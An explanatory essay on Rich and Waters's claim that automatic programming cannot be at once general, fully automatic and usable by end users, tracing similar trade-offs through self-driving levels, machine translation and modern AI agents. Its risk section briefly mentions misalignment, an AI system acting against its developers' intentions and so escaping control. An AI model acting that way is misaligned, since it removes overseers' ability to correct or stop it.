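# Generality, Full Automation and Direct Use by End Users in AI Systems: The Three-Way Trade-off and Whether Narrower Scope Reduces Risk

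## What do general-purpose, fully automatic and end-user-oriented mean?

Automatic programming is the old goal of having a computer write programs from a description of what somebody wants. In the 1950s the term covered assemblers and compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, but nobody would use it that way today. By the 1980s people expected far more. In "Automatic Programming: Myths and Prospects" (*IEEE Computer*, August 1988), Charles Rich and Richard Waters, researchers on MIT's Programmer's Apprentice project, set out to identify which of these expectations were realistic.

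Rich and Waters's best-known claim concerns three properties people wanted from an automatic programming system: that it be general-purpose, that it be fully automatic, and that people who aren't programmers can use it directly. They thought a system could have any two of these and that every working approach gave up the third. The claim still matters because people now want the same three properties from AI systems of all kinds. Deliberately giving one up, for example by confining a system to one subject or keeping a person in charge of it, is also a common proposal for making AI safer.

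### The cocktail-party description

*Approaches to Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1992) begins with what it calls the "cocktail party" description of the field. In this description, an end user, meaning the person who wants the result, knows the subject but nothing about programming, and writes a brief requirement. The system, which has programming knowledge but no knowledge of the subject, returns an efficient program, and no one has to do any more programming. Aalto University's *Automated Software Engineering Myth*, a page from a course on language models and software, still uses this passage to introduce the topic.

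"End-user oriented" means that the system communicates directly with end users. A cash machine is end-user oriented because customers can withdraw money without knowing how the bank's computers work, whereas a compiler is not, because it accepts only text that a programmer has learned to write.

"General purpose" means "working as well in one domain as in another". The compiler meets this definition because it handles a payroll program and a chess program equally well. A spreadsheet fits it less well. Rich and Waters observe that it makes some kinds of program remarkably easy to write and others startlingly difficult. The definition is more about consistency across domains than quality, so a system that is superb at contracts but hopeless at tax doesn't meet it, even though a system that is mediocre at everything does.

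"Fully automatic" means "requiring no human assistance". Rich and Waters illustrate this with household appliances. If you want a self-cleaning oven clean, you just push a button. A vacuum cleaner lets you get much more done than a broom, but you still have to do the vacuuming. They expected future automatic programming systems to resemble vacuum cleaners.

### Assistance from whom?

Rich and Waters clearly didn't intend "no human assistance" to forbid a system from asking its user anything, as a literal reading would. They describe programming as a process "featuring continual dialogue between end user and programmer", and they expected an automatic system to take part by explaining its assumptions so that the user could correct them. In their sample dialogue, the user wants a program that reads a number written in octal (base 8) and returns its value. The system points out that nothing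 limits the size of the answer, while the largest integer available is 32,767, and the user tells it to return −1 when a number is too big. When the user later decides to allow minus signs, the system warns that −1 could now be a real answer as well as the signal for failure.

The paper's layout supports the same reading. Rich and Waters list two separate myths, one that the three features can go together and another that a user hands over a requirement once and then waits. So they can't have meant full automation to rule out communication between the user and the system before the result is delivered.

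They seem to have used "fully automatic" to mean that no expert stands between the person who wants the result and the system that produces it. In their example of a company that needs new accounting software, an accounting expert, a systems analyst and a programmer stand between the manager and the finished code. An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps towards a goal with tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent that did the work of all three experts would still be fully automatic if it stopped once to ask the manager which of two offices the figures should cover.

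But the end user has to be able to answer the questions. The scripted exchange about octal numbers is therefore a poor model, since most accountants have no view on integer overflow. A system can ask an accountant whether unpaid invoices count as income, but if it asks which database to use, the accountant will have to find an expert.

This looser reading, on which asking the user a question doesn't count as assistance, also makes the three-way trade-off a claim that later systems could refute. Rich and Waters held that no requirement is ever complete, so any system doing open-ended work for end users will need to ask them something. If asking counted as assistance, the trade-off would be true almost by definition.

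Rich and Waters sorted the approaches of their day by the property each gave up. The bottom-up approach gives up end-user orientation and offers skilled users a higher-level language for instructing the machine. The narrow-domain approach gives up generality to serve end users automatically within one subject. The assistant approach gives up full automation and helps a skilled person who stays in charge.

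### Levels of automation and the operating domain

Each property comes in degrees, and the best-known scale for any of them comes from cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually called J3016, defines six levels. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, explains them in plain words in *Levels of Automation*. From Level 0 to Level 2, a person drives and watches the road. Level 0 provides warnings and emergency interventions, Level 1 helps with steering or speed control, and Level 2 helps with both. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it can't go on. At Level 4 it drives without a person's help within limited service areas, and at Level 5 it does so on all roads and in all conditions.

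Under the standard, the level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on one trip. The level depends on the role the designers gave each party, regardless of what people actually do. Someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is therefore driving negligently at Level 1, not operating at Level 3.

A Level 4 system works only within set limits, called its operational design domain, or operating domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's glossary, takes the term from J3016 and lists the usual kinds of restriction: place, environment, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. At Level 5 the domain is unlimited, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a summary of an international standard for specifying such domains.

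So the ladder measures both automation and generality. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 increases automation. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) describes this step as a change in who is responsible for the fallback, since a Level 4 car must reach a safe state with no human available. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 increases generality. In Rich and Waters's terms, a Level 4 taxi takes the narrow-domain approach because it serves end users and needs no expert, but works only in some places.

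Waymo's robotaxis show how such a domain shifts. In November 2026 the company ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas and offered freeway trips in five markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding traffic back. On 11 November the state barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides in every market but continued them on city streets (Kelety, Associated Press, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Twelve days after the ban it also paused its whole San Francisco Bay Area service ahead of heavy rain and flooding (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*,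 2026). It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Waymo's city service thus stayed fully automatic but became less general, while its freeway cars were no longer fully automatic.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* points out that a human chooses the car's destination at every level of driving automation, including Level 5, and nobody thinks this makes the car less automatic. Much the same is true of an agent that asks its user what they want.

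Regulators now expect manufacturers to specify the domain. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other traffic a system would meet (law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

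*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades a software agent's autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In its example, the user requests a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and request stay the same, and only the division of work changes. When the user is the operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search queries. When the user is a consultant, the agent writes the plan and asks which literature to pursue. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent can have little of it.

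This scale measures how much the user takes part but not how much the user has to know, so an agent's place on it doesn't determine whether the agent is fully automatic in Rich and Waters's sense. An agent that consults its user counts as fully automatic if it needs the user's preferences, but not if it needs the user's professional judgement.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to ranking automation on a single ladder, as the SAE levels and their ancestor, a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, both do, because this implies that every gain in automation reduces human control. He instead puts automation and human control on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control, piano playing is the reverse, and he thinks good design can often provide high levels of both. His examples are persuasive for tools that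 a person operates from moment to moment, but they help less with a system that works alone for hours, where control depends mostly on what the person asked for at the start and whether anyone can step in later.

Generality is a matter of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade it separately from autonomy and apply both scales to systems as different as AlphaGo (a program that plays the board game Go), ChatGPT-3.5 and a Waymo car. End-user orientation also varies, even within a single product. Anyone can total a column in a spreadsheet, but more complex uses can require something like a programmer. Rich and Waters note that maintaining a complex spreadsheet over the years differs very little from maintaining a program.

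### Three things that "narrow" can describe

People call AI systems narrow for different reasons, and the differences matter when narrowness is supposed to make a system safe.

One sense of "general-purpose" concerns the range of tasks a model can do. AlphaGo only plays Go, while the large language models inside today's agents can do many kinds of task. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, which lists the Act's definitions, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that competently handles many different kinds of task, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Such a model is still general-purpose if a company sells it as a tax helper.

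Scope can also mean what a product is offered for. The EU AI Act calls this the "intended purpose", the use that a provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes a similar but more detailed description, an operating domain for AI systems in general, which includes the subject area. Defining this domain tells people where to deploy the system but doesn't remove any capabilities from the model.

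The last is which tools, accounts and places a system is permitted to access. Feng and colleagues call this agency and distinguish it from autonomy. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

Suppose an airline uses a language model for its customer-service chat. The airline offers the chat only for questions about flights, so the product is narrow. The chat can look up a booking but cannot issue a refund, so its permissions are narrow too. The underlying model can still write code and discuss chemistry. Waymo's cars have also faced limits on both capability and permission. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its cars in snow two months later, which reflects a limit on what they could do. The freeway ban limited what the cars were permitted to do, although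 the reason for it was a shortcoming in their capabilities.

### Accident, misuse and loss of control

Whether a limit makes a system safer depends on the kind of harm. An accident is harm that nobody intended, such as injury to a patient who follows wrong medical advice from a chatbot. Misuse is harm that a user intends, such as fraud. Loss of control is harm from a system that people can no longer correct or stop.

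Published schemes group the risks a little differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to guide, divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts unreliability and loss of control under malfunctions, and its systemic group covers wider effects such as those on jobs. The AI Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is broader than misuse in the sense above. It covers any predictable use outside the intended purpose, including innocent use, so most people would call some of what it covers an accident.

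*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts harms by the remedies that work against them, which is more helpful for judging a limit. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically cut the risk when there is no adversary. The remedy for misuse is to check whether a model has a dangerous capability and, if so, to secure it and restrict its deployment. The strategy for misalignment, where a system acts against its developers' intentions (the usual route to loss of control), starts with good oversight.

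A limit can greatly reduce one of these harms without affecting another. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some of them drove into flooded roads in Texas. Keeping robotaxis off the road during storms prevents that sort of accident, but it doesn't stop a passenger from using one to leave a robbery on a dry day. Checking every passenger's identity might deter the robber, but it wouldn't make the car any less likely to drive into floodwater.

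Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want to cause harm. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, but that until such methods exist, preventing misuse depends heavily on good governance and on controls outside the model.

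## Why did Rich and Waters think the three could not be combined?

For Rich and Waters the obstacle was knowledge. They spread their argument over several of the "myths" they wanted to dispel, but it comes down to five steps:

1. A listener can act on a brief request only by knowing the subject well enough to fill in what the request leaves out.
2. Every request leaves something out, because nobody can write down everything they want.
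3. A system that serves end users in every field, with no expert in between, will receive such requests about every subject.
4. So the system has to be an expert in every subject.
5. AI was nowhere near that, so nobody could build the system.

Steps 1 to 4 describe what the system would need. Only step 5 rules out the combination, and it is a judgement about the AI of the time. Rich and Waters called the combination a "pragmatic impossibility" and saw "no hint" that AI was close to such superhuman performance. They didn't prove that the three properties conflict, and their argument doesn't imply that a machine with expert knowledge of every subject would have to give one up.

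### A brief request needs a knowledgeable listener

Their main example is a company that needs new accounting software. The manager, who probably knows only the basics of accounting, writes a short, vague requirement. The accounting expert expands it into a detailed one that other accountants can check. The systems analyst, who has to understand both programming and a good deal of accounting, turns that into a specification for the programmer. Even the programmer needs to know a little accounting, or the software probably won't work. In this chain, someone who knows nothing about programming never talks to someone who knows nothing about accounting. In the cocktail-party description, a manager has that conversation with a system that knows only programming.

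Rich and Waters's argument is stronger than their wording suggests. They say that the listener must know at least as much about the subject as the speaker, which isn't very demanding when the speaker is a manager who knows little about it. But the finished software has to satisfy accountants, and most of what the accounting expert contributes is knowledge the manager never had. So the system has to know more when the end user knows less.

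Rich and Waters refer readers to David Barstow, who worked on automatic programming at the oil-services company Schlumberger. Engineers there lower instruments into a borehole, and analysts work out from the readings what the rock contains. Barstow's *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1984) describes an analyst who wants to know the proportions of clay, quartz, silt and pore space. The reliable readings give four equations with five unknowns, which algebra alone can't solve. But an analyst knows that silt is essentially ground-up quartz, so the instruments respond to both in the same way. Treating them as one material leaves four equations with four unknowns, and the analyst can tell silt from quartz in a separate step. A system that knew only mathematics and programming could not have solved the problem.

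Barstow also examined the programs that Schlumberger already used. In a typical program, about a quarter of the calculating code did the central calculations. The rest dealt with special situations, such as a result that put more water in the rock than the rock could hold. He concluded that the difficulty came from the amount of knowledge the software drew on, not from its algorithms.

Barstow went further than Rich and Waters, who left open the possibility that one system could cover every domain. He thought that any system that let people with no computing background describe problems informally would clearly be specific to one domain. His experience also shows that a domain can be too small. Analysts never used his prototype, φ0, very widely, mainly because it handled only equations, and some of their work also needed sequences of steps and conditions.

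### No requirement is complete

Rich and Waters illustrate this point with the software that controls a cash machine. In a simple description of a withdrawal, the customer inserts a card, enters a password, and chooses an account and an amount, and the machine pays out. This leaves out what the screens look like, where the bank stores the passwords, and how it stops its own staff from stealing them. It also leaves out how quickly the machine must respond and what it should do about a card that someone has tampered with. A complete requirement would list every possible error by the customer, the machine, the central computer and the communication lines, with the right response to each. The bank also wants the software to be efficient, readable, cheap and ready soon, and it would struggle to say in advance how much of one quality it would give up for another.

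Rich and Waters argue that contracts work only when both sides make an honest effort, since a party that wants to cheat can always do so while keeping to the letter. This is their reply to people who defend the idea of a complete requirement by comparing it to a contract. Adding detail to a requirement is therefore no substitute for a system that tries to do what the user meant. An automatic system has to make reasonable assumptions about whatever the requirement leaves open, rather than do the least that the words allow, and it needs to know the subject to judge which assumptions are reasonable.

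Rich and Waters expected end users to learn to write longer and more careful requests, but they thought that people who craft, debug and maintain such requests would in effect be programming. End users without special skills could not use a system that depended on such requests.

### How small errors add up

Missing details matter because a system that guesses each one correctly almost every time can still get the whole program wrong more than half the time. The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from Rich and Waters. Suppose the treasurer of a sports club asks for a program to track membership fees. The request leaves 40 decisions unstated, such as what a member who joins in March should pay, and the system guesses each correctly 98% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%.

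| Case | Decisions left to guess | Accuracy of each guess | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treasurer's request | 40 | 98% | 45% |
| A much larger job | 200 | 98% | 2% |
| A template for club fees fixes 30 decisions | 10 | 98% | 82% |
| Questions to the treasurer settle 20 decisions | 20 | 98% | 67% |
| A more knowledgeable system | 40 | 99.9% | 96% |

The template is an example of the narrow-domain approach, because someone who knows about club fees has made most of the decisions in advance. Asking questions keeps the system fully automatic as long as the treasurer can answer them, but if answering them takes a programmer, the system follows the assistant approach.

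The more knowledgeable system gives up none of the three, so the trade-off could in principle disappear as AI improves. The improvement needed depends on the size of the job. Even if each guess were 99.9% likely to be right, a system that had to make 200 guesses would get them all right only about 82% of the time.

Real guesses aren't independent, because a system that misunderstands how clubs work will get many details wrong at once. If the average stays at 98%, this clustering makes a perfect result more likely, so 45% is probably too low. Perfection is also a harsh standard, since many details have more than one acceptable answer and the treasurer can ask for changes after trying the program. But the treasurer has to notice a mistake first, and a wrong refund rule might go unnoticed for a year.

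### The same argument about machine translation

Machine translation researchers had a very similar debate about three decades earlier. In 1952, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist at the Hebrew University, was probably the only person working more than half-time on the subject. By 1960 he thought that many of his colleagues were pursuing an illusion, fully automatic high-quality translation.

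Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based his case on a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. Reading more of the text wouldn't help the machine, because the text doesn't mention the sizes of pens.

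Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, in a sense, because they can infer them when needed. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, without having stored either fact. Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

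He attached this demonstration to a longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, in which he told practical researchers to give up either quality or full automation. Rough output would be good enough for many purposes, and for the rest a human "post-editor" would have to correct the machine's work. He particularly disliked smooth, grammatical translations that were about 95% right, because readers would have few clues to which parts were wrong.

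Bar-Hillel argued, much as Rich and Waters did, that a short text assumes knowledge the machine lacks. But he went further, and thought he had nearly demonstrated that the goal was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

For the next four decades, the main way to get high-quality translation without a post-editor was to restrict the text. The best-known case is TAUM-Météo, or METEO, which a University of Montreal group developed to translate Canadian weather forecasts from English into French. According to Kittredge (1981), it was the first system whose translations of large quantities of unedited text normally needed no revision.

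METEO went into use in May 1977. Thouin (1982), in *The METEO System*, explains that it rejected any sentence that was ambiguous, didn't fit its grammar or contained a word missing from its dictionary, and sent that sentence to a human translator. About 18,000 words of weather text needed translating each day. METEO picked out the bulletins it was built for, about 11,000 words, and translated about 80% of those without help.

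Church and Hovy (1993) point out in *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation* that the 80% figure measures how much of the text METEO translated without a professional's help, not how much of its output was correct. They report that the system later reached 97% on 20 million words a year, largely because of better communications equipment, since garbled messages had caused many of the failures.

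METEO's success was hard to repeat. The same group next built TAUM-Aviation, a system for translating aircraft maintenance manuals. Macklovitch (1984) recounts that they built it around 70,000 words of hydraulics manuals and demonstrated it successfully in public in March 1979. But Church and Hovy cite an evaluation in which it cost about a quarter more than human translation. Although the translating itself was cheaper, revising the machine's output cost more than twice as much as revising a person's.

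For the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta, METEO's developers wanted to translate American weather forecasts. Chandioux and Grimaila (1996), in *"Specialized" Machine Translation*, report that these differed too much from Canadian ones, though both were in English, to simply reuse the old language model. The developers built a new version, which achieved 93.2%, and bilingual Canadian meteorologists corrected its output during the Games.

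Outside such domains, users had to accept one of Bar-Hillel's two compromises. Church and Hovy's survey suggests that giving up full automation was often disappointing. In a Canadian government trial, human translation was about twice as fast as machine translation with post-editing when the testers counted every step, and no participant wanted to keep using the system for the same texts. Giving up quality worked better. From 1963 to 1973, researchers at nuclear centres in Italy and the United States read uncorrected machine translations. In a 1972–73 survey, 96% of these users had recommended the service to colleagues or said they would, although they found about a fifth of the text unintelligible.

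Bar-Hillel's limits still held in 2001. The Translation Research Group's *Machine Translation* (2001) said that systems could produce high-quality translations only of text from a narrow domain with restricted vocabulary and grammar. It estimated that less than ten percent of what people translated was suitable for publication-quality machine translation.

General-purpose language models then overtook the specialised systems. In 2025 WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems, used harder source texts and whole documents, and professional annotators marked the errors for most language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). According to a co-author's slides, dedicated translation engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below large language models on every task (Dranch, 2025, *WMT 2025 Machine Translation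 Benchmark*). By 2026 Wu, Troshin and colleagues could enter all 23 translation directions with a single method (*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, 2026). Their language model drafted several translations of each passage, and other models chose the best by comparing them in pairs.

A person can probably still improve a machine translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank the 2026 entries. Machine translations that people had corrected came first, with an average rank of 1.3. Strong general-purpose models were near the top, and translations that people had written from scratch were in the middle, at 13.3. An automatic judge may prefer translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine output does, so human judges would be needed to settle whether the models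 beat the human translators.

Bar-Hillel was right for decades about what machines could do, but he was wrong to say "altogether". Language models learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from their training text, including the sizes of toy boxes and playpens. This is quite close to the suggestion he had dismissed, except that nobody had to write the encyclopedia by hand.

Machine translation is only partly a precedent for programming, because a finished text determines most of what its translation should say, while a request for a program leaves much more open. It is therefore good evidence that the need for general knowledge can stop being the obstacle, but weaker evidence that a system can fill in everything a user left unsaid.

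### Other "pick two" claims

Rich and Waters's claim would be wrong if someone built one system that took requests from people in any field, asked them only questions they could answer, and returned programs that a professional would accept. Several later writers have made claims of the same form about AI, but about different properties, so different evidence would count against them.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave the best-known recent version of the trade-off in a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He said that, for now, an AI agent can be any two of general-purpose, automated and deployed where the stakes are high, but not all three. He calls an agent general-purpose if people can instruct it to do different tasks, unlike software built for one task.

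He gives reliability as the reason, whereas Rich and Waters gave knowledge. His team measured how consistently agents succeed, how well they cope with small changes in their surroundings, whether they can tell when they have failed, and how much damage their failures do. Over roughly two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

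He gives the example of two agents that both score 70% on a benchmark. One always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, so a business can safely give it those. The other fails unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which makes it fairly useless for work that nobody checks.

Narayanan's version replaces end-user orientation with high stakes. It therefore allows a system to have all three of Rich and Waters's properties if little depends on the result. An assistant that plans dinners for anyone who asks could be general, automatic and easy to use, because a bad recipe does little harm. In an earlier interview, Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he similarly said that agents that write research reports had been more useful than agents that shop because a mistake in a report does less harm than a mistaken purchase.

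A reader of Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, complained that the talk hadn't really defined "automated" or "high-stakes". Narayanan replied that there is a logical reason to expect the trade-off, since unreliable agents are too risky to leave unsupervised when much is at stake, but that it is "ultimately an empirical claim". He had first posted it a year earlier and had seen no convincing counterexample since. He thought overcoming the trade-off would take either substantial progress on reliability or something non-technical, such as insurance for AI.

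Insurance is an odd item on that list, because it would make companies more willing to use an agent that sometimes fails, even though it wouldn't make the agent any less likely to fail. So the claim is partly about how much risk people will accept. A reckless company could deploy an unreliable general agent for high-stakes work tomorrow, but that clearly isn't the kind of counterexample Narayanan has in mind. To refute him, an agent would need to do many kinds of important work unsupervised and have a record that justified trusting it.

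Employment figures can't settle the matter either. Narayanan notes that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, even though machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. He attributes this partly to demand, since there is practically no limit to how much people could translate. If he is right, translators could keep their jobs even if machine translation no longer required their help.

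People concerned with AI safety sometimes propose generality, agency and alignment as a different trio. Agency here means choosing and pursuing open-ended goals, and alignment means the system's goals match what people want. On this view, a system that answers questions can be general and aligned because it doesn't act by itself, and a self-driving car can be agentic and aligned because it only drives, but a system that was both general and agentic would be hard to align.

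This conjecture differs from Rich and Waters's in a way that matters for safety. The obstacle they described shrinks as AI becomes more knowledgeable, but a system that knows more doesn't necessarily have better goals and may be more dangerous if its goals are bad. The conjecture is also much harder to test. A user can run a program and see whether it works, but an agent that has behaved well so far might still behave badly in a new situation. And because the conjecture says only that no system can *fully* excel at all three, its defenders could treat any small flaw as confirmation.

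Business researchers have adapted an older trade-off from the philosophy of science, between generality, accuracy and simplicity. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) illustrates it with BloombergGPT, a language model trained mainly on financial data. BloombergGPT beat the more general GPT-3 on financial tasks, as expected from the trade-off. But GPT-4, an even more general model, then beat BloombergGPT on financial tasks and was just as easy to use.

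They argue that the trade-off moved rather than disappeared, because engineers, compliance staff and prompt specialists work behind the simple chat window the user sees. This is a reasonable description of how companies use AI, but the claim is hard to refute because almost any useful product has complexity somewhere behind it. It also doesn't count against full automation in the sense used by Rich and Waters, who asked whether an expert has to stand between the user and the result. An engineer who built the system last year doesn't stand between them.

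Some other trilemmas have been proved mathematically. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) is about an agent that should choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately, and act without asking for approval. The paper proves that an agent can't do all three perfectly if its tasks are genuinely uncertain and the person in charge enforces a meaningful safety standard, though it can do any two perfectly. For example, an agent could report its confidence accurately and never ask for approval, but only by choosing safer, less useful actions. The proof doesn't rule out an agent that comes close on all three.

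Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove an even stricter result with methods similar to Gödel's and Turing's. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. For any system that is both, there are problems that a person can easily and provably solve but the system can't. They define human-level reasoning as always matching or exceeding people, so one such problem is enough to rule it out. A system could fail this test and still be better than people at almost everything they care about. No product could refute the theorem, so critics can only look for a mistake in the proof or argue that the definitions are too strict to matter in practice.

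## How does each approach work, and what does it give up?

Rich and Waters use one small problem from their sample dialogue, a program that reads octal numbers, to compare ways of instructing a computer. Each position in an octal number stands for a power of 8, so for the text " 124 " the program returns 1×64 + 2×8 + 4, or 84. If the text isn't an octal number, the program returns −1.

### Bottom-up: better languages for programmers

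The bottom-up approach raises the level of the language programmers write in, so the compiler does more of the work. Fortran did this for people who had been writing machine code. By 1992 the next step was the "very high-level" language, with SETL as the standard example. SETL lets programmers work with sets and lists without deciding how the computer stores them, and it borrows phrases such as "for all" and "there exists" from logic.

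The English description of the octal problem is two sentences long and doesn't mention minus signs or numbers too big for the computer to hold. The SETL version is ten lines long and leaves no such gaps, because a computer has to be able to run it. If the number is too big, for example, the program overflows, so the programmer has decided what happens in that case, perhaps without noticing.

One line of the SETL program does the arithmetic:

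```
return +/[D*8**(#Digits-i): D in Digits(i)];
```

`Digits` is the list of digits in the text, here [1, 2, 4], and `#Digits` is its length. `D` stands for each digit in turn and `i` for its position. `**` means "to the power of", and `+/` adds up a list. So the line builds the list [64, 16, 4] and adds it up to get 84.

A computer that followed this line literally would waste effort. It would work out a power of 8 for every digit and store a list that it needs only for a moment. The favoured remedy was program transformation. A transformation is a rewrite rule with a pattern to look for, conditions that must hold, and new code to replace the old. Normally the new code computes exactly the same result. Rich and Waters take the line through a chain of these rules:

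1. One rule, used twice, splits the line into separate statements that build the list, add it up and return the total. Another inserts a test that is always true, only because the next rule's pattern includes a test.
2. Two more rules turn the building and the adding into loops. Slightly simplified and with clearer names, the code is now:

```
terms := [];
for i := 1 to #Digits;
  terms := terms with Digits(i)*8**(#Digits-i);
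end for;
total := 0;
for j := 1 to #terms;
  total := total + terms(j);
end for;
return total;
```

3. Some tidying removes the always-true test and moves `total := 0` out from between the loops. The loops then fit the pattern of a rule that merges them, and the list disappears.
4. After another small rearrangement the loop fits Horner's rule, a shortcut from algebra. The program no longer computes powers of 8. It multiplies the running total by 8 and adds the next digit:

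```
total := 0;
for i := 1 to #Digits;
  total := total*8 + Digits(i);
end for;
return total;
```

For 124, the total goes from 1 to 10 to 84. This takes at least eleven rewrites for one line of SETL, and the other lines would need many more.

The example makes the process look easier than it is, because Rich and Waters already knew which rule to apply next. At each step many other rules would also have fitted. The rule that splits a statement and the rule that joins two statements fit almost anywhere, so a system could alternate between them forever. Other choices look sensible but rule out better programs later. `#Digits` never changes inside the loop, so an optimiser would normally compute it once, before the loop starts. But the pattern for Horner's rule includes `#Digits` inside the loop, so the rule no longer fits after the move. The system would end up with a slower program and no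 sign that it had missed a better one.

Designers could restrict a transformation system to a few safe rules, and several compilers contained small modules of that kind. Otherwise the system had to ask its user for advice. This ruled out end users, since someone who doesn't know what a loop is can't say whether to move `#Digits` out of one. Giving advice was hard for programmers too. The SETL compiler let them specify how to store particular sets, but Rich and Waters report that working out what to recommend could be very difficult. In 1992, transformation systems that took advice were still confined to the laboratory.

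### Specifications that a machine can check

Logic takes the bottom-up idea further. Rich and Waters also describe the octal problem with a precondition, which the text must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the answer must satisfy. These formulas define a correct answer precisely without favouring any way of computing it, but a reader can hardly tell that they are about octal numbers. In principle, a computer could produce the program by proving that an answer satisfying the formulas always exists, but the theorem provers of the time could make only simple deductions.

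Programmers now call such a description a formal specification. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that tools such as Lean can prove that code always satisfies its specification, even in odd cases that nobody thought to test. He noted in December 2025 that these tools were still used mainly in research projects.

AI has largely removed the obstacle that stopped researchers in 1992. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof that it was correct. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, though the three sets of tasks were not identical. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that AI has since improved so much at proofs that by autumn 2026 it was using Lean to solve million-dollar problems in mathematics. Metz adds that someone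 still has to write down how an application should behave before AI can verify it in this way.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that step matters, using 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. In one, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it computed the edges of the plot wrongly. The formal specification for the fix requires every point to lie within the edges and at least one point to touch each edge. Without the second condition, a fix that set the edges much too far apart would pass.

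An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the 500 issues without help, judged by hidden tests. When it received a correct specification, it resolved about 95%. Knowing which functions to change accounted for part of this gain, raising the rate to 88.2% on its own. When the agent had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one.

The specification also gave much better assurance that a fix was right. When Ma and colleagues had other models search for inputs on which the unaided agent's fixes behaved differently from the official ones, the agent's success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. Some of these differences may be reasonable choices, since the original reports are often vague. With a correct specification, about 94% of the issues ended in a fix that passed the tests, came with a proof and matched the proved code.

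According to the audit, the agent's own specifications didn't help because only 56% of them passed, and the rest usually covered only part of what the issue required. The correct specifications came from a process that had already seen the official fix, which nobody has when starting a new task.

A proof also can't show that a specification matches what somebody meant. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) calls this the intent-specification gap. Software can check that a specification is well formed, but a person has to judge whether it is the right one. The owner of the histogram can see that the picture is wrong but probably can't tell whether the formula for the box is right. The machine-checked successor to the bottom-up approach has automated the programming and the proving, but it still needs an expert to read the specification.

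### Narrow-domain: few possible programs

A narrow-domain system doesn't need that expert because its designers have made most of the decisions in advance. Rich and Waters thought database query systems were perhaps the greatest commercial success in automatic programming. These let people with no programming skills retrieve records and produce customised reports, so a sales manager could get a list of customers who owe more than $1,000, sorted by region. Requests like this combine a few operations, such as selecting, sorting and totalling, so a system that handles each operation well can handle most combinations. Query systems had completely taken over simple applications but weren't suitable for complex ones.

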